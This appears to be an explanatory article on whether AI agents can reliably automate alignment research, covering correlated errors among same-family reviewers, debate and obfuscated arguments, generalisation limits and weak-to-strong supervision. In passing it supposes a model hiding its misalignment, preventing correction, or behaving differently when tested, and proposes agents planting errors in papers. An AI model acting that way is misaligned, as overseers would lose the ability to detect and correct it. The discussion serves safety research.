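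Agents with the same weights and training are also likely to have the same ideas. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy followed one basic approach, and 95% of those for power seeking used another. The agents had read the same literature survey and one another's results, so their shared weights can't fully explain the convergence. Claude models did the research, reviewed the code, ran the behavioural audits and judged the results. People inspected samples from every benchmark beforehand, but a blind spot common to Claude models could have affected every later stage. Nothing in the results suggests that one did, but an audit by the same family of models would be a poor test for one.

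Finally, agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully. That means more errors in total, less time to look for each one, and more hidden connections between studies. Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how much any of this matters, but they suggest an experiment to do so. One team would use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team, also with AI help, would try to find them.

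### Why later correction may come too late

Science has progressed despite much bad judgement. Physicists believed in the luminiferous aether until the Michelson-Morley experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. This kind of correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in fields such as psychology.

In alignment, people may discover that an assessment was over-optimistic only once the misaligned model is in use, when it may be too late to correct the error. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must be reliable at the hard judgements the first time.

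Griffin explains in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* why systematic errors that reviewers miss affect alignment more than other AI research. More direct feedback is usually less safe. A developer who wants a model to make money can start with a pretend trading account, move on to a real one and then let the model run a company. Each step gives more realistic feedback at a higher but tolerable risk. Alignment may have no such steps, since its safe tests may reveal little about what matters and its most informative test is far too dangerous.

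This argument is weaker if models improve gradually. A mildly misaligned model that is too weak to do lasting damage could reveal a mistake in the methods used to assess it, which researchers could fix before the next model. A reader of Griffin's post finds it encouraging that AI progress has been fast but continuous, with smaller gaps between releases. Correction would then work for the early generations, but only until a model could hide its misalignment or prevent people from correcting it, and developers may not know when that happens.

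### Learning from tasks that people can check

Human ratings are unreliable for these hard judgements, so developers could instead train agents on a related task with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues use the example of designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. An agent could practise by predicting the results of existing honesty tests, which researchers can check, and it might learn a lot about what makes models lie. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns to predict the results of bad tests, and nobody can directly measure how well it does on the real task.

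Bowkis and colleagues aren't reassured by how well models already write, because people can judge writing reliably enough to train models on it directly.

Researchers have long disagreed about how far to trust generalisation. Irving recalls that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, argued around 2018 that a model trained on enough good behaviour would keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. Irving is more sceptical, partly because of his work on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. Its developers trained it to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions, but when they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. That was around 2022, and Irving accepts that more capable models may generalise better, but he doesn't think developers should rely on generalisation as much as they do.

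### Debate and arguments with a hidden flaw

Another approach is to help people judge hard questions, for example by splitting the questions into smaller ones or by having two AI systems debate the answer. Ideally, the judge in a debate only has to evaluate the one step on which the two sides disagree.

Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, ran experiments in which people argued about the answers to physics problems before a judge who didn't know the solutions. The researchers found several tricks that let dishonest debaters win and changed the rules to stop them, but they could not fix one serious problem, now called an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater presented a long, complicated argument that was wrong somewhere, but neither side knew where. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a flaw, and the opponent replied that anyone who knew of a flaw should be able to point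 to it.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps and each one looks 99% likely to be right. A judge would accept any of them. If the steps are independent, though, the chance that the whole argument is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that there is no good solution yet, and that amplification and other ways of using AI to supervise AI could fail for the same reason. Experiments with current models can't settle how serious the problem is, because the models' accuracy declines after a few turns of debate, while people can argue productively for hours.

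Splitting up a safety assessment still leaves some parts that are hard to judge, and someone has to combine the answers. In the example with ten studies, ten reviewers could each correctly report that their study halves the odds if its assumption holds. The person who combines the reports still has to notice that all ten studies rely on the same assumption. Existing methods were mostly designed for arguments in which each conclusion follows from the steps before it, and they have no good way of combining probabilities that depend on one another.

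Engineers who write safety cases sometimes draw such dependencies as a network, which makes the calculation possible once someone has identified the dependencies. One participant in the forum discussion has tried building an interface that lists the assumptions and datasets that several studies share, lets a researcher repeat an experiment with one click, and assigns a second agent to try to refute the first. None of the versions so far has been useful enough to replace the participant's usual way of working.

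### Condensed research and finished projects

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check thoroughly. A second agent would read only these studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. The condensed version would score higher if the predictions were more accurate, and developers could use this score to train agents to condense research well.

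The method would reduce the amount of reading and the number of results to combine. But the score rewards agreement with the original conclusions, whether or not they are true, so a perfect condensation of the ten studies would contain the same doubtful assumption. A person reading one short study might be more likely to notice the assumption, which would be the main benefit.

To test these remedies, researchers need difficult questions with known answers. They could use research projects that finished after a model's training data ends. The model would receive the notes, code and meeting records up to some point and continue the project. Researchers would then compare its decisions with what the original team did and found. They could also use sandwiching, in which non-experts get AI help with questions that experts can judge.

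Tests built from finished research projects would be much closer to real research than a benchmark of short questions. However, they can only use projects whose answers people have found, so they leave out the questions on which everyone is still wrong. A test built from physics projects finished in 1880 would have penalized a model for doubting that the aether existed.

Irving and Jacob Pfau, another of the paper's authors, have since helped found Sequent, a research organisation that will itself rely heavily on automation. Its founders consider automated alignment research possible, though perhaps not in time. They want to use theory and experiment together because each can expose false progress that the other misses. This is like moving from one shared assumption to two in the table. The benefit depends on theory and experiment being truly different. The founders acknowledge that their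 proofs will concern simplified models of AI systems, so experiments must still test whether the results apply to real ones.

### Would people believe the research?

One reader of the summary by Bowkis and colleagues argues, in reply to the paper, that people won't trust AI research enough for it to mislead them badly. The reader expects researchers to notice that some AI-written papers are bad without knowing which ones, and to discount all of them. Millions of AI-written papers might then persuade people only as much as thousands of human ones. The main harm would be wasted effort, although some people would still pick out the evidence that suited them.

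This is plausible, but it matters how people apply the discount. Suppose they trust each study so little that it lowers the odds of scheming by only 10% instead of 50%. If they treat the studies as independent, 66 of them would still bring the probability from 50% to below 0.1%, and agents could produce that many very quickly. To avoid false confidence, people would have to limit how much the whole body of research can persuade them, which again requires some idea of what the studies have in common.

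Another reader, who works on testing robots and other physical AI systems, thinks the hard part is smaller than the paper suggests. Engineers in that field measure how many of the relevant situations their tests cover, and they have procedures for finding kinds of situation they overlooked. Once they find a concrete failure, they can often turn it into an ordinary check. The reader says this approach does not help with combining correlated evidence or with a model that behaves differently because it is being tested.

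### Starting with what can be measured

Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly because the paper's argument is weaker there. If a benchmark decides whether a training method works, a reviewer's mistaken opinion can't make a failed method count as a success. They accept that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise. They also warn that alignment could still fall behind, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and each attempt to fix them would need many long and expensive runs.

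Someone still has to decide whether a good score means the model is safe. This may be easier than evaluating hundreds of methods one by one, and people can spend more time on it if agents do the rest.

Wen and colleagues go further and argue that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would make it possible to tackle problems that have no measurable score. For example, a stronger model could then learn from people to judge whether a safety assessment is sound, and become better at it than they are.

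That would require a method that corrects the teacher's consistent mistakes without knowing in advance what they are. The agents' best methods compared the teacher's labels with the strong model's existing predictions. This can work if the two make different mistakes. But a strong model trained mostly on human writing may have picked up the same mistaken assumption as its teacher, and their agreement would then make both look more reliable than they are.

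Researchers could use finished research projects to test whether a model trained on experts' answers gets closer to the truth than the experts did. They would collect questions that experts had answered wrongly before a later result corrected them, then train the model on the experts' answers without giving it access to that result.
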